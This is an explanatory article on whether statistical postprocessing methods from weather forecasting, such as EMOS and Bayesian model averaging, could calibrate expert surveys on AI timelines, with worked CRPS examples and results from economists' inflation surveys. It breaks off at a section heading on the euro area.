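# Expert surveys on AI timelines as forecast ensembles, and whether statistical postprocessing improves their calibration

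## Ensembles, calibration and the surveys in question

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity that a forecaster reads together as a rough probability distribution. The practice comes from meteorology. Weather models start from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, and small errors in that estimate grow as the forecast extends further ahead. In 1992, weather centres in Europe and the United States therefore began running their models many times, each from a slightly different starting state or with slightly different settings. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) describes the present system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces 51 forecasts four times a day, up to 15 days ahead. If ten of the 51 show a gale on Thursday, a forecaster can estimate the chance of a gale at about one in five.

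That arithmetic assumes that every member is an equally plausible future, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) sets out. The real weather should then look like another draw from the same distribution, but often it doesn't. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to badly distributed starting states and to faults in the models, such as in how they represent processes too small for their grid. Runs of one model share its faults, so their forecasts can be close to each other and still all be wrong.

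Better models have not eliminated the problem. Kocsis and Baran checked the wind-speed forecasts of two European Centre ensembles, one based on physics and one on machine learning, against observations from more than 9,000 stations in the autumn of 2025. Both ensembles were far too narrow and scored worse than a baseline that ignored the weather models and used the 50 most recent wind speeds as its ensemble. Kocsis and Baran then applied postprocessing, which corrects a forecast with a statistical rule fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. A common rule is a regression called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). The corrected forecasts beat the baseline up to eleven days ahead, though they were still somewhat too narrow.

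A survey has much the same form as a weather ensemble. In *Predicting Inflation*, Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2010) treated a panel of economists' forecasts of American inflation as a distribution, with equal probability on each forecast. They acknowledge that the panel is just a collection of single forecasts, which the economists may never have meant as a distribution. But a weather ensemble is also a collection of single forecasts, and meteorologists have used those well after correcting them. Inflation also fell outside the panel's whole range of forecasts too often, a defect that weather ensembles share.

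Disagreement among forecasters is different from uncertainty. If ten economists all expect inflation of 2%, the spread of their answers is zero, even though each may be quite unsure of the figure.

If the spread of a panel's forecasts is a poor guide to their error, the panel's past errors might be used to correct them. The question is whether this can be done for AI surveys, in which researchers and other forecasters estimate when machines will reach some level of ability. Corrected expert surveys exist in other fields. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, gave two figures for each of six events: the median of the experts' probabilities, and a version adjusted by a "pessimism calibration". Whether an AI survey can support such an adjustment depends on what data the correction requires, which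 is easier to see after defining the measures of a good forecast.

### Measuring a forecast distribution

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution is, and it can be measured before the outcome is known. Neither is much use alone. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) gives the extreme case of a forecast with all its probability on a single value, which is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. The usual aim is therefore the narrowest distribution that is still calibrated.

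An ensemble can be checked with a rank histogram, a bar chart of where the outcome falls among the members over many forecasts. When K members are sorted from lowest to highest, the outcome can fall in K + 1 places: below all the members, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the outcome behaves like one more member, every place is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the outcome falls at the two ends too often and the histogram is U-shaped. Too wide an ensemble produces a hump in the middle, and a biased one produces a slope. The uncorrected wind forecasts of 2025 produced a clear U, slightly heavier on the low side.

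Interval coverage checks calibration with one number, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. A 90% interval should contain about 90% of outcomes. The full range of an ensemble with K members should contain (K − 1)/(K + 1) of them, because two of the K + 1 places where an outcome can fall lie outside the range. That is 96% for 50 members and 94% for a panel of thirty, but only 50% for a panel of three. Even a well-calibrated panel will therefore miss occasionally, and a very small one will miss often, so it takes a run of outcomes to show that something is wrong.

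For events that either happen or don't, the standard measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

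An inflation rate or an arrival date is not a yes-or-no matter, and for these forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the quantity will be z or less, and y for the value that actually occurs. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}$ is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any one threshold z, the squared bracket is the Brier penalty on the question "will it be z or less?", and the integral adds up that penalty over all thresholds. Lower is again better. The score is also proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they really believe.

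For M equally weighted members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ the integral becomes a sum, here in the form that *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), a paper on training the European Centre's machine-learning ensemble, also uses:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_m-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}|x_m-x_n|.$$

The preprint of *Predicting Inflation* misprints the factor in front of the double sum as 1/M². The formula takes the members' average distance from the outcome and subtracts a term that grows with their spread. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error (*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, 2026).

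Suppose three people expect a milestone in 2, 3 and 4 years, and it arrives after 6. Their errors are 4, 3 and 2 years, with a mean of 3. The differences between their forecasts add up to 8, counting each pair in both orders, and dividing by 18 gives a spread term of 0.44. Subtracting that from the mean error gives a CRPS of 2.56. If their forecasts were instead 1, 3 and 5 years, the mean error would still be 3, but the spread term would double to 0.89 and the CRPS would fall to 2.11.

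| Members | Outcome | Mean distance to outcome | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.44 | 2.56 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Widening an overconfident ensemble thus lowers its penalty, even though the centre is as wrong as before. But if the milestone had arrived in year 3, the wider panel would have scored twice as badly as the narrow one. If it arrived in year 6, moving the narrow panel three years later would have helped far more than widening it. Choosing the right correction and its size requires earlier forecasts and their outcomes, as well as the three answers.

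With few members, the plain CRPS slightly favours overconfident ensembles. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) also gives a "fair" version, which replaces 2M² with 2M(M − 1). The two scores in the example would then be 2.33 and 1.67, but for a panel of several hundred people the difference is negligible. The fair version is also harder to justify for surveys, because according to *Ensemble-size-dependence* its guarantee holds when the members are independent draws from one distribution, and experts who read the same papers are hardly independent.

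### The four surveys

Since 1990, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly survey of university and private-sector economists. The economists forecast inflation and other macroeconomic variables for the current quarter and each of the next four. The European Central Bank has a survey of the same name.

The respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) are researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks and jobs, when it will be able to do all tasks and jobs, and how good or bad the consequences will be.

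The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists each month, along with 60 superforecasters (people chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panelists forecast measurable quantities, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030, and larger developments, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

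*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters spent four months in 2022 trying to persuade one another. They gave probabilities for catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and answered shorter-term questions on the same subjects.

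ESPAI is large enough that its size is not the problem. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15%. Single questions have fewer answers because the organisers randomly assigned each respondent only some of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It reports 774 on the full automation of labor (FAOL), which asks the same about every occupation, and around 250 on each of 39 narrower tasks. Even 250 is five times the number of members in the European Centre's ensemble. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, so the ensemble consists of rough distributions, whereas Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir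 had single numbers.

A large sample gives a precise estimate of what researchers think. The 2023 survey had a narrower confidence band around its average forecast than the 2022 survey, which Grace and colleagues attribute to having more respondents, not to greater agreement among them. Surveying every AI researcher would shrink that band to nothing, but we would be no surer when advanced AI will arrive.

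It is much easier to find more respondents than more independent information. AI researchers see the same model releases and benchmark results, and if these mislead one researcher they will probably mislead many. Another thousand answers would average out individual errors but not the error that all respondents share. Respondents don't have exactly the same information, though. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, gave a 40% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, about twice the panel's median. Mayland had put a lot of weight on a public remark by the head of Google DeepMind, and suspected that some of the other forecasters had never seen it. Still, public remarks like this reach many forecasters at once.

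Known outcomes are even scarcer, which may be a more serious problem for postprocessing, because each event supplies only one outcome however many people forecast it. Kocsis and Baran fitted each of their corrections to the preceding 60 days of forecasts and observations, and had data from thousands of stations. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir had 115 quarters of inflation forecasts. There are no outcomes yet for high-level machine intelligence, and the only one will come when it is achieved and the forecast is no longer needed.

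In principle, forecasts of nearer milestones can be checked sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first ESPAI, noted that respondents expected many of the survey's milestones within ten years and that these would provide evidence of how reliable individual experts are. LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (spring 2026) compared the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had made nine months earlier. But measuring calibration requires outcomes, which can be slow to arrive. When the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting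 tournament?* reviewed the 2022 XPT, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, and some of those were about hydrogen prices and carbon capture rather than AI.

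## How ensemble model output statistics corrects a forecast

Long before EMOS, meteorologists corrected weather forecasts with ordinary linear regression. Such a regression also gives a margin of error, based on the typical size of its past errors, but that margin is the same whether or not the ensemble members agree. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) proposed a regression whose margin of error can grow and shrink with the disagreement among the members.

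The method needs the members' forecasts for the case at hand and a training set of earlier ensemble forecasts, each with the value that actually occurred. Write $\bar X$ for the mean of the members' forecasts and $S^2$ for their variance. In its simplest form, EMOS gives the unknown quantity Y a normal distribution:

$$Y\sim\mathcal N\bigl(a+b\bar X,\;c+dS^2\bigr).$$

The coefficients a, b, c and d come from the training set, and c and d cannot be negative.

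### What each coefficient repairs

The centre of the forecast depends on a and b. If an ensemble is always two degrees too warm, a = −2 and b = 1 remove the error. A value of b below 1 helps when high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low.

The width depends on c and d. The constant c is the variance that remains when all the members agree, so it allows for errors they share. The coefficient d converts the members' disagreement into uncertainty, magnifying the disagreement if d is above 1 and discounting it if d is below 1.

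Suppose that the fit gives a = 0.5, b = 0.9, c = 2 and d = 1.5, and that today's members have a mean of 12 and a variance of 1. The corrected mean is 0.5 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.3 and the corrected variance is 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5. In a normal distribution, the central 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Before the correction it runs from 10.7 to 13.3, and afterwards from 8.9 to 13.7, which is nearly twice as wide. The same coefficients have different effects on other days:

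| Members' mean | Members' variance | 80% interval before | Corrected mean | Corrected variance | 80% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 10.7 to 13.3 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 8.9 to 13.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 exactly | 11.3 | 2 | 9.5 to 13.1 |
| 12 | 4 | 9.4 to 14.6 | 11.3 | 8 | 7.7 to 14.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 to 7.4 |

When the members agree completely, the raw ensemble's interval has zero width, while the corrected forecast's interval is still 3.6 units wide. In the last row, the centre doesn't move because the bias is zero at a forecast of 5 with these coefficients.

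If disagreement among the members has had no relation to the size of their error, the fit puts d near zero. Every forecast then has the same width, set by c alone. This happened in Gneiting and colleagues' example, a forecast of air pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia in May 2000. Over the preceding training period, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error was only 0.11, and the fitted d was 0.00. The five members' forecasts ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The EMOS interval with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome was 1007.3 to 1011.9, about a third as wide, and the observed pressure fell inside it. The correction doesn't always widen a forecast. In 28% of the study's pressure forecasts, the corrected interval was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble.

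A near-zero d can also be misleading. For the pressure forecasts, d was mostly negligible when Gneiting and colleagues fitted a separate weight to every member, but mostly positive when they ruled out negative weights. They suggest that strong correlations between the members can hide a link between spread and error.

### Fitting the coefficients

To fit the coefficients, a computer searches for the values that would have given the best forecasts over the training set. "Best" requires a score, and Gneiting and colleagues used the CRPS. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution:

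$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left\{z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here y is the outcome, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The search substitutes $a+b\bar X$ for μ and $c+dS^2$ for σ², averages the score over the training cases, and adjusts the coefficients until the average stops falling.

If the outcome in the worked example is 9.5, the correction improves the raw forecast's score from 1.94 to 1.08. If the outcome is 12, the correction worsens the score from 0.23 to 0.54. No set of coefficients gives the best score for every outcome, so the coefficients are fitted to give the lowest average score.

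The older way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the training outcomes most probable. This is equivalent to minimising a logarithmic score, in which the penalty for a miss grows with its square. When a miss grows from two standard deviations to six, the squared term rises from 2 to 18, while the CRPS (with σ = 1) rises only from 1.45 to 5.44. A few extreme misses therefore count for much more under maximum likelihood, and the easiest way to reduce their penalty is to widen every forecast. When Gneiting and colleagues tried both methods on temperature forecasts, intervals that should have contained 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with minimum CRPS, and the maximum-likelihood intervals were about 9% wider. The average CRPS differed by less than 1%, so fitting by minimum CRPS is a refinement and doesn't explain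 the method's gains.

The length of the training set matters more. Weather services usually fit the coefficients to a rolling window of recent days and refit them daily as outcomes arrive. A short window adapts quickly when the season or the weather model changes, but it makes the coefficients noisy. Gneiting and colleagues tried every window from 19 to 62 days for their pressure forecasts. Errors fell sharply as the window grew to about 30 days, stayed level until 45, and then rose slowly, presumably because the older cases came from a different season. The team chose a 40-day window based on errors for the same days they later used to test the method. This could make the results look slightly too good, but errors varied so little around 40 days that the effect is probably small.

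#### Equal or separate weights

The simple formula gives all members the same weight. Gneiting and colleagues mostly used a longer one, which replaces $b\bar X$ with $b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m$ so that each of the m members has its own weight. Separate weights only make sense if each member can be identified from one forecast to the next. This was true of their five members, because each took its starting data from a different system for estimating the state of the atmosphere. The 50 perturbed runs of the European Centre's ensemble can't be distinguished in this way, so Kocsis and Baran gave them equal weights.

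Separate weights helped only a little, since equal weights made the scores up to 7% worse. Three of the five members used starting data from the same American agency, and their forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. Regression has difficulty separating the contributions of such similar forecasts, so small changes in the training data can move weight from one to another. At Hope Airport, one of the three received a weight of −0.16, so a higher pressure forecast from that member lowered the combined forecast.

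Gneiting and colleagues regarded such weights as something of an artifact, so they set any negative weight to zero and refit the others. This removed two of the three related members from the pressure forecasts, both nearly duplicates of the one that remained, and the scores stayed practically the same.

### Bayesian model averaging

EMOS puts one normal curve over the whole ensemble. Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, proposed in the same month, puts a curve on each member and mixes them:

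$$p(y\mid f_1,\dots,f_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,g_k(y\mid f_k).$$

The forecast of member k is $f_k$, and $g_k$ is a normal curve with mean $a_k+b_kf_k$ and standard deviation σ. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and each is the probability, estimated from the training period, that member k will be the best of the set.

The fit has three stages. First, a separate regression for each member gives $a_k$ and $b_k$. The expectation-maximisation algorithm then finds the weights and σ. It starts from a guess at their values and estimates, for every past case, the probability that each member was the best one. It averages those probabilities to get new weights, calculates a new σ from the errors, and repeats the process until the estimates converge. Finally, Raftery and colleagues adjusted σ to minimise the CRPS.

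The variance of the mixture splits into two parts. Write $\tilde f_k$ for the corrected forecast $a_k+b_kf_k$, and $\bar f$ for the weighted mean of these corrected forecasts. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(\tilde f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{fitted width}}.$$

The spread of a raw ensemble measures only the disagreement among its members. It omits the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew in advance which member was best. The spread can therefore rise and fall with the forecast error and still be too small.

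Raftery and colleagues illustrate this with a temperature forecast for Packwood, a town in Washington State, in June 2000. Two members forecast about 11°C and the other three between 17 and 19°C, so the mixture had two peaks, one over each group. The members' weights and corrected forecasts give a disagreement variance of 8.5, or a standard deviation of 2.9°C. The actual temperature was about 19.5°C, above all five forecasts but inside the mixture's 90% interval.

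When all the members have the same weight and the same regression, BMA's disagreement term becomes b² times the members' variance (computed with divisor K). BMA then has the same variance as EMOS with c = σ² and d = b². EMOS can discount or magnify the disagreement, depending on the training data, whereas in this version of BMA, b determines how much the disagreement counts. But BMA can represent a panel that has split into two camps, which EMOS can't do with a single normal curve.

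Members of real panels also drop out or miss a round, and some can't be distinguished in a way that would justify separate weights. Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting adapted BMA to both situations in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*.

### The original weather experiments

Both methods were first tested on 48-hour forecasts of air pressure and surface temperature from the University of Washington's ensemble, which covered the Pacific Northwest. The ensemble ran on 102 days between January and June 2000, with about 16,000 pressure and 56,000 temperature observations to check it against. Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on the last 39 of those days, fitting it each time to the 40 most recent days with known outcomes. Raftery and colleagues used a 25-day window for BMA.

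The table compares two-thirds intervals because the range of a calibrated five-member ensemble should contain 4/6 of outcomes. It also includes an ensemble in which each member was corrected for bias but the spread was not adjusted.

| Forecast | Outcomes inside the 66.7% interval | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressure (millibars)** | | | |
| Past observations only | 67.0% | 11.8 | 3.32 |
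| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.9 | 1.61 |
| Bias-corrected members | 40.7% | 2.8 | 1.66 |
| EMOS | 65.9% | 4.7 | 1.39 |
| **Temperature (degrees)** | | | |
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.6 | 2.07 |
| Bias-corrected members | 31.1% | 2.4 | 1.89 |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.4 | 1.61 |
| BMA | 66.9% | 5.3 | 1.62 |

EMOS cut the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 14% for pressure and 22% for temperature, and brought coverage close to its target for both. BMA did about as well on temperature. A forecast from past observations alone also had good coverage for pressure, but its intervals were two and a half times as wide as those of EMOS.

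The bias-corrected rows isolate the effect of correcting each member's bias, which pulls the members towards the same long-run average and so towards each other. For pressure, this made an already narrow ensemble narrower, and its CRPS rose. For temperature, bias correction helped but accounted for less than half of the total improvement. Almost all the rest came from adjusting the forecast's width, since the mean absolute error of the central forecast barely changed, from 2.28 to 2.23 degrees.

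Raftery and colleagues also simulated ensembles with known faults. In three of the simulations, the members were unrelated to the outcome, and their spread was right, too small or too large. BMA covered between 66% and 67% of outcomes each time. It set the regression slopes near zero, so it effectively ignored the members and forecast the historical average. Forecasts can therefore be calibrated even when the experts know nothing, provided there are past outcomes to average. When the simulated ensemble was already calibrated and informative, BMA made it slightly too cautious, covering 71.7% of outcomes instead of 66.7%.

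### Current versions

EMOS is still one of the most widely used methods of its kind, according to *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026). The normal curve suits temperature and pressure, and forecasters use other distributions for other quantities. Kocsis and Baran used a normal curve cut off at zero for wind speed, and Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir used a two-piece normal, whose halves can have different widths, for inflation.

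The method also works on the newest weather models. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of EMOS in the British Met Office's operational postprocessing system, fitted to data from October 2024 and tested on the following three months. EMOS improved a physics-based ensemble and the European Centre's machine-learning ensemble by similar amounts at every lead time. The machine-learning model's developers had trained it to minimise the CRPS, so training on that score does not make later correction at each weather station redundant.

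Machine-learning variants mostly still predict a distribution, but with a more flexible formula. Gradient boosting, one such extension, adds predictors step by step according to how much each improves the fit. In *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025), basic EMOS for wind gusts uses only the mean and standard deviation of the gust forecasts, while the boosted version can also use other weather variables, places and dates. Distributional regression networks, one of the methods in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), replace the linear formulas with a neural network.

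These methods usually beat EMOS when there is plenty of data, but a simpler correction may do better when outcomes are scarce. Kocsis and Baran left out the neural networks because they had only five months of forecasts, but they did compare EMOS with quantile regression, a more flexible method that estimates each percentile of the forecast separately. EMOS did better for the first week, significantly so for the first three or four days. They think this is because EMOS has so few coefficients that they could fit it to each station separately, whereas they had to pool stations into groups for the quantile regressions.

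### What the method needs

The first requirement is many comparable past cases. The Washington ensemble had about 550 temperature observations a day, so a 40-day window supplied about 22,000 to fit eight coefficients. The number of independent cases was much smaller, because neighbouring stations have similar weather on the same day. Fits to single stations give a better idea of the minimum number of cases needed. Kocsis and Baran fitted four coefficients to 60 days at each station and found that with 30 days the models became unstable for forecasts more than ten days ahead. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues managed with a single month. Four coefficients therefore seem to need between 30 and 60 cases, and more when the forecasts are poor.

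For the correction to work, past errors must also resemble future ones. Vannitsem and colleagues call this a standing problem for weather services, because every upgrade to a weather model changes its errors and can make the correction temporarily worse. One remedy is to rerun the new model on old weather, which produces years of consistent training data but takes a lot of computing. Another is to discard data from before the upgrade. Preliminary tests in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) favoured fitting EMOS only to data since the last upgrade, even though a longer record was available.

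A correction can make forecasts worse even when the data are good. In *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions*, Friedli, Ginsbourger and Bhend (2020) applied EMOS to rainfall forecasts for Switzerland. It lowered the CRPS by 4.5% on average one day ahead, but in summer and early autumn it often made the forecasts worse. They therefore used the training data to test whether the correction had helped in each place and month, and kept the raw forecast where it had not. This lowered the CRPS by up to another 1.7% but made calibration slightly worse.

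Outcomes must also be known soon after the forecasts are made. For the two-day forecasts that the Washington ensemble issued on 30 June 2000, the newest training case was a forecast from 28 June, whose outcome became known on 30 June. For a ten-year forecast, the most recent measurable error is from a forecast made ten years earlier, perhaps by different people using different methods.

This list does not include independence among the members. The Washington ensemble's temperature forecasts had correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, and both methods worked. Much of that correlation was harmless, since good forecasts of the same weather rise and fall together. In the simulation of a perfectly calibrated ensemble, any two members had a correlation of 0.92. The damage comes from shared errors, and the Washington members evidently had many, because 71% of the observed temperatures fell outside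 the range of the five forecasts.

Combining ensemble members helps less when they share errors. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues blended pairs of ensembles for forecasts two days ahead. Differences between the paired ensembles lowered the CRPS by about 12% for the British physics-based model and the European machine-learning model, but by about 9% for the two European models. The European models are related because the machine-learning one was trained on data that the European Centre had produced with its physics-based one.

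But EMOS can still correct a panel whose members share errors. If the shared error is constant, the term a removes it. If it varies unpredictably from day to day, a cannot remove it, but c can widen the forecast enough to allow for it. EMOS estimates the size of both errors from past outcomes, so it can correct for them even when the members' agreement hides them. Comparing the five Washington forecasts with one another could not have shown how wrong they all were on a given day, and it took weeks of observations to find out how wrong they usually were.

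## What postprocessing gained on surveys of economists

A survey of economists provides one outcome per variable each quarter, so collecting 40 training cases takes ten years, compared with 40 days at a single weather station. Economic surveys are therefore a harder test of postprocessing than weather forecasts, and a closer parallel to surveys of AI experts. The gains were also smaller than for weather. The corrections widened the economists' forecast distributions enough to fit their past errors, but rarely moved the central forecast closer to the outcome.

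### Inflation in the United States

The panel that Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir studied forecasts the quarterly change in consumer prices, expressed as an annual rate. In a typical round, about 30 economists reply in the middle of a quarter, each with five forecasts. The first, called a nowcast, is for the current quarter, which is already half over. The last is for the same quarter of the next year.

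Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir fitted a separate correction for each of the five horizons, using the preceding 40 quarters. They tested the corrections on the 59 quarters from mid-1995 to early 2010. They couldn't give each economist a separate weight, because members stay on the panel for only about six years on average and nearly all miss rounds. Their version of EMOS therefore uses only the panel's median and variance.

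They also needed a standard for comparison. The traditional one is a no-change forecast, which assumes that inflation will stay at its latest rate. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir introduced a probabilistic no-change forecast, which treats the 20 most recent quarterly rates as an ensemble and gives each a probability of 1/20. This forecast is the same at every horizon and uses no economics. The traditional forecast would be better if inflation wandered with no tendency to return to an average, while no forecast could beat the long-run version of the probabilistic one if each quarter's rate were an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

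The economists forecast the current quarter much better than both standards, with an average error of 0.89 percentage points, against 1.45 for the probabilistic forecast's median and 1.81 for the traditional forecast. For later quarters their average error rose to about 1.5 points, and the probabilistic forecast's median, which is the median of the past five years' inflation, did just as well. The traditional forecast missed by about 2 points, so comparing the economists with it alone would have made them look skilful a year ahead.

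#### A fitted forecast

The forecast for the first quarter of 2008, made one quarter earlier, illustrates the correction. This version of the regression could draw on the 20 past inflation rates as well as the panel. The panel's median was 2.90% and its standard deviation 0.82 points. The past rates had a median of 3.30% and a standard deviation of 1.86. The regression's two-piece normal curve has a peak μ, a width σ₁ below it and a width σ₂ above it. Without the terms whose coefficients were zero, the fit was

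$$\mu=0.36+0.53\times2.90=1.90,$$

$$\sigma_1=\sqrt{0.52\times0.82^2}=0.59,\qquad \sigma_2=\sqrt{3.10\times1.86^2}=3.27.$$

The corrected forecast peaks one point below the panel's median. But the curve is so much wider above the peak than below it that about 85% of the probability lies on the upper side, and the distribution's median is 3.67%. Inflation turned out to be 4.66%, which was more than two standard deviations above the panel's median, but under the corrected forecast the chance of a rate at least that high was about one in three.

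The panel contributed little to this success. The spread of its forecasts determined only the narrow lower half of the curve, and the width of the upper half came entirely from past inflation.

#### The scores

The table gives the average CRPS over the 59 quarters for three of the five horizons. The second row shows a method the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had been trying out, which centres a normal curve on the panel's median and bases its width on the median's errors over the past 40 quarters. The mixture in the fifth row combines two normal curves, one centred on the panel's median and one on the median of the 20 past rates. The weight and width of each curve come from the training data. For the second quarter of 2005, for example, the panel's curve received 59% of the weight.

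| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | Same quarter next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw panel | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Panel median, width from past errors | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Regression on the panel alone | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Regression on the panel and past inflation | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mixture of the panel and past inflation | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Probabilistic no-change forecast | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

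The misprinted CRPS formula in the preprint doesn't seem to have affected these numbers, since Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's 2012 slides have the right formula and the same scores.

Postprocessing gained almost nothing for the current quarter. For the later quarters, the regression on the panel alone lowered the CRPS by 7% and 11%. Nearly all of this came from adjusting the spread, because the average error of the central forecast only fell from 1.44 to 1.42 points for the next quarter and stayed at 1.49 a year ahead. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir concluded that adjusting the spread was generally useful but adjusting the location was not. They also tried a bias correction in the mixture, but dropped it because it made forecasts of new quarters worse.

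The Philadelphia method does not use the disagreement among the economists, yet it scored about as well as the regression. Most of the useful information was therefore in the panel's past errors, and the current spread of its forecasts added little.

Even the improvement in width is uncertain. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir applied the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference between two forecasts' scores with how much that difference varies over time. If the regression on the panel were no better than the raw panel, gains as large as those at the four longer horizons would occur by chance about 8% to 13% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

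The mixture did pass the test at the three longest horizons, with p-values of 1% or less. But the probabilistic no-change forecast beat the raw panel just as convincingly at those horizons, and the mixture scored no more than 0.01 better than that forecast at the one-year horizon. The mixture's success shows mainly that past inflation was a better guide than the panel, and is weak evidence that a correction can extract more from what experts say. The mixture also requires past values of the quantity being forecast, which don't exist for the first arrival of a technology.

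#### Three periods

The results for separate periods help to explain why correcting the centre failed. These are the forecasts for the same quarter of the next year, before and after the regression on the panel alone:

| Outcomes in | Average error, raw | Average error, corrected | CRPS, raw | CRPS, corrected | CRPS, probabilistic no-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
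| 2001–2005 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2006–early 2010 | 2.45 | 2.52 | 2.17 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Moving the centre helped in the middle period but did slight harm in the other two, so the economists' bias evidently didn't persist. Their overconfidence was more stable, so the corrected distribution had a lower CRPS in all three periods.

The last period includes the final quarter of 2008, when prices fell at an annual rate of 9.2%. The corrections relied on the previous ten years, which included no comparable fall. Changing the length of the training window made little difference to the results.

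### Growth and inflation in the euro area

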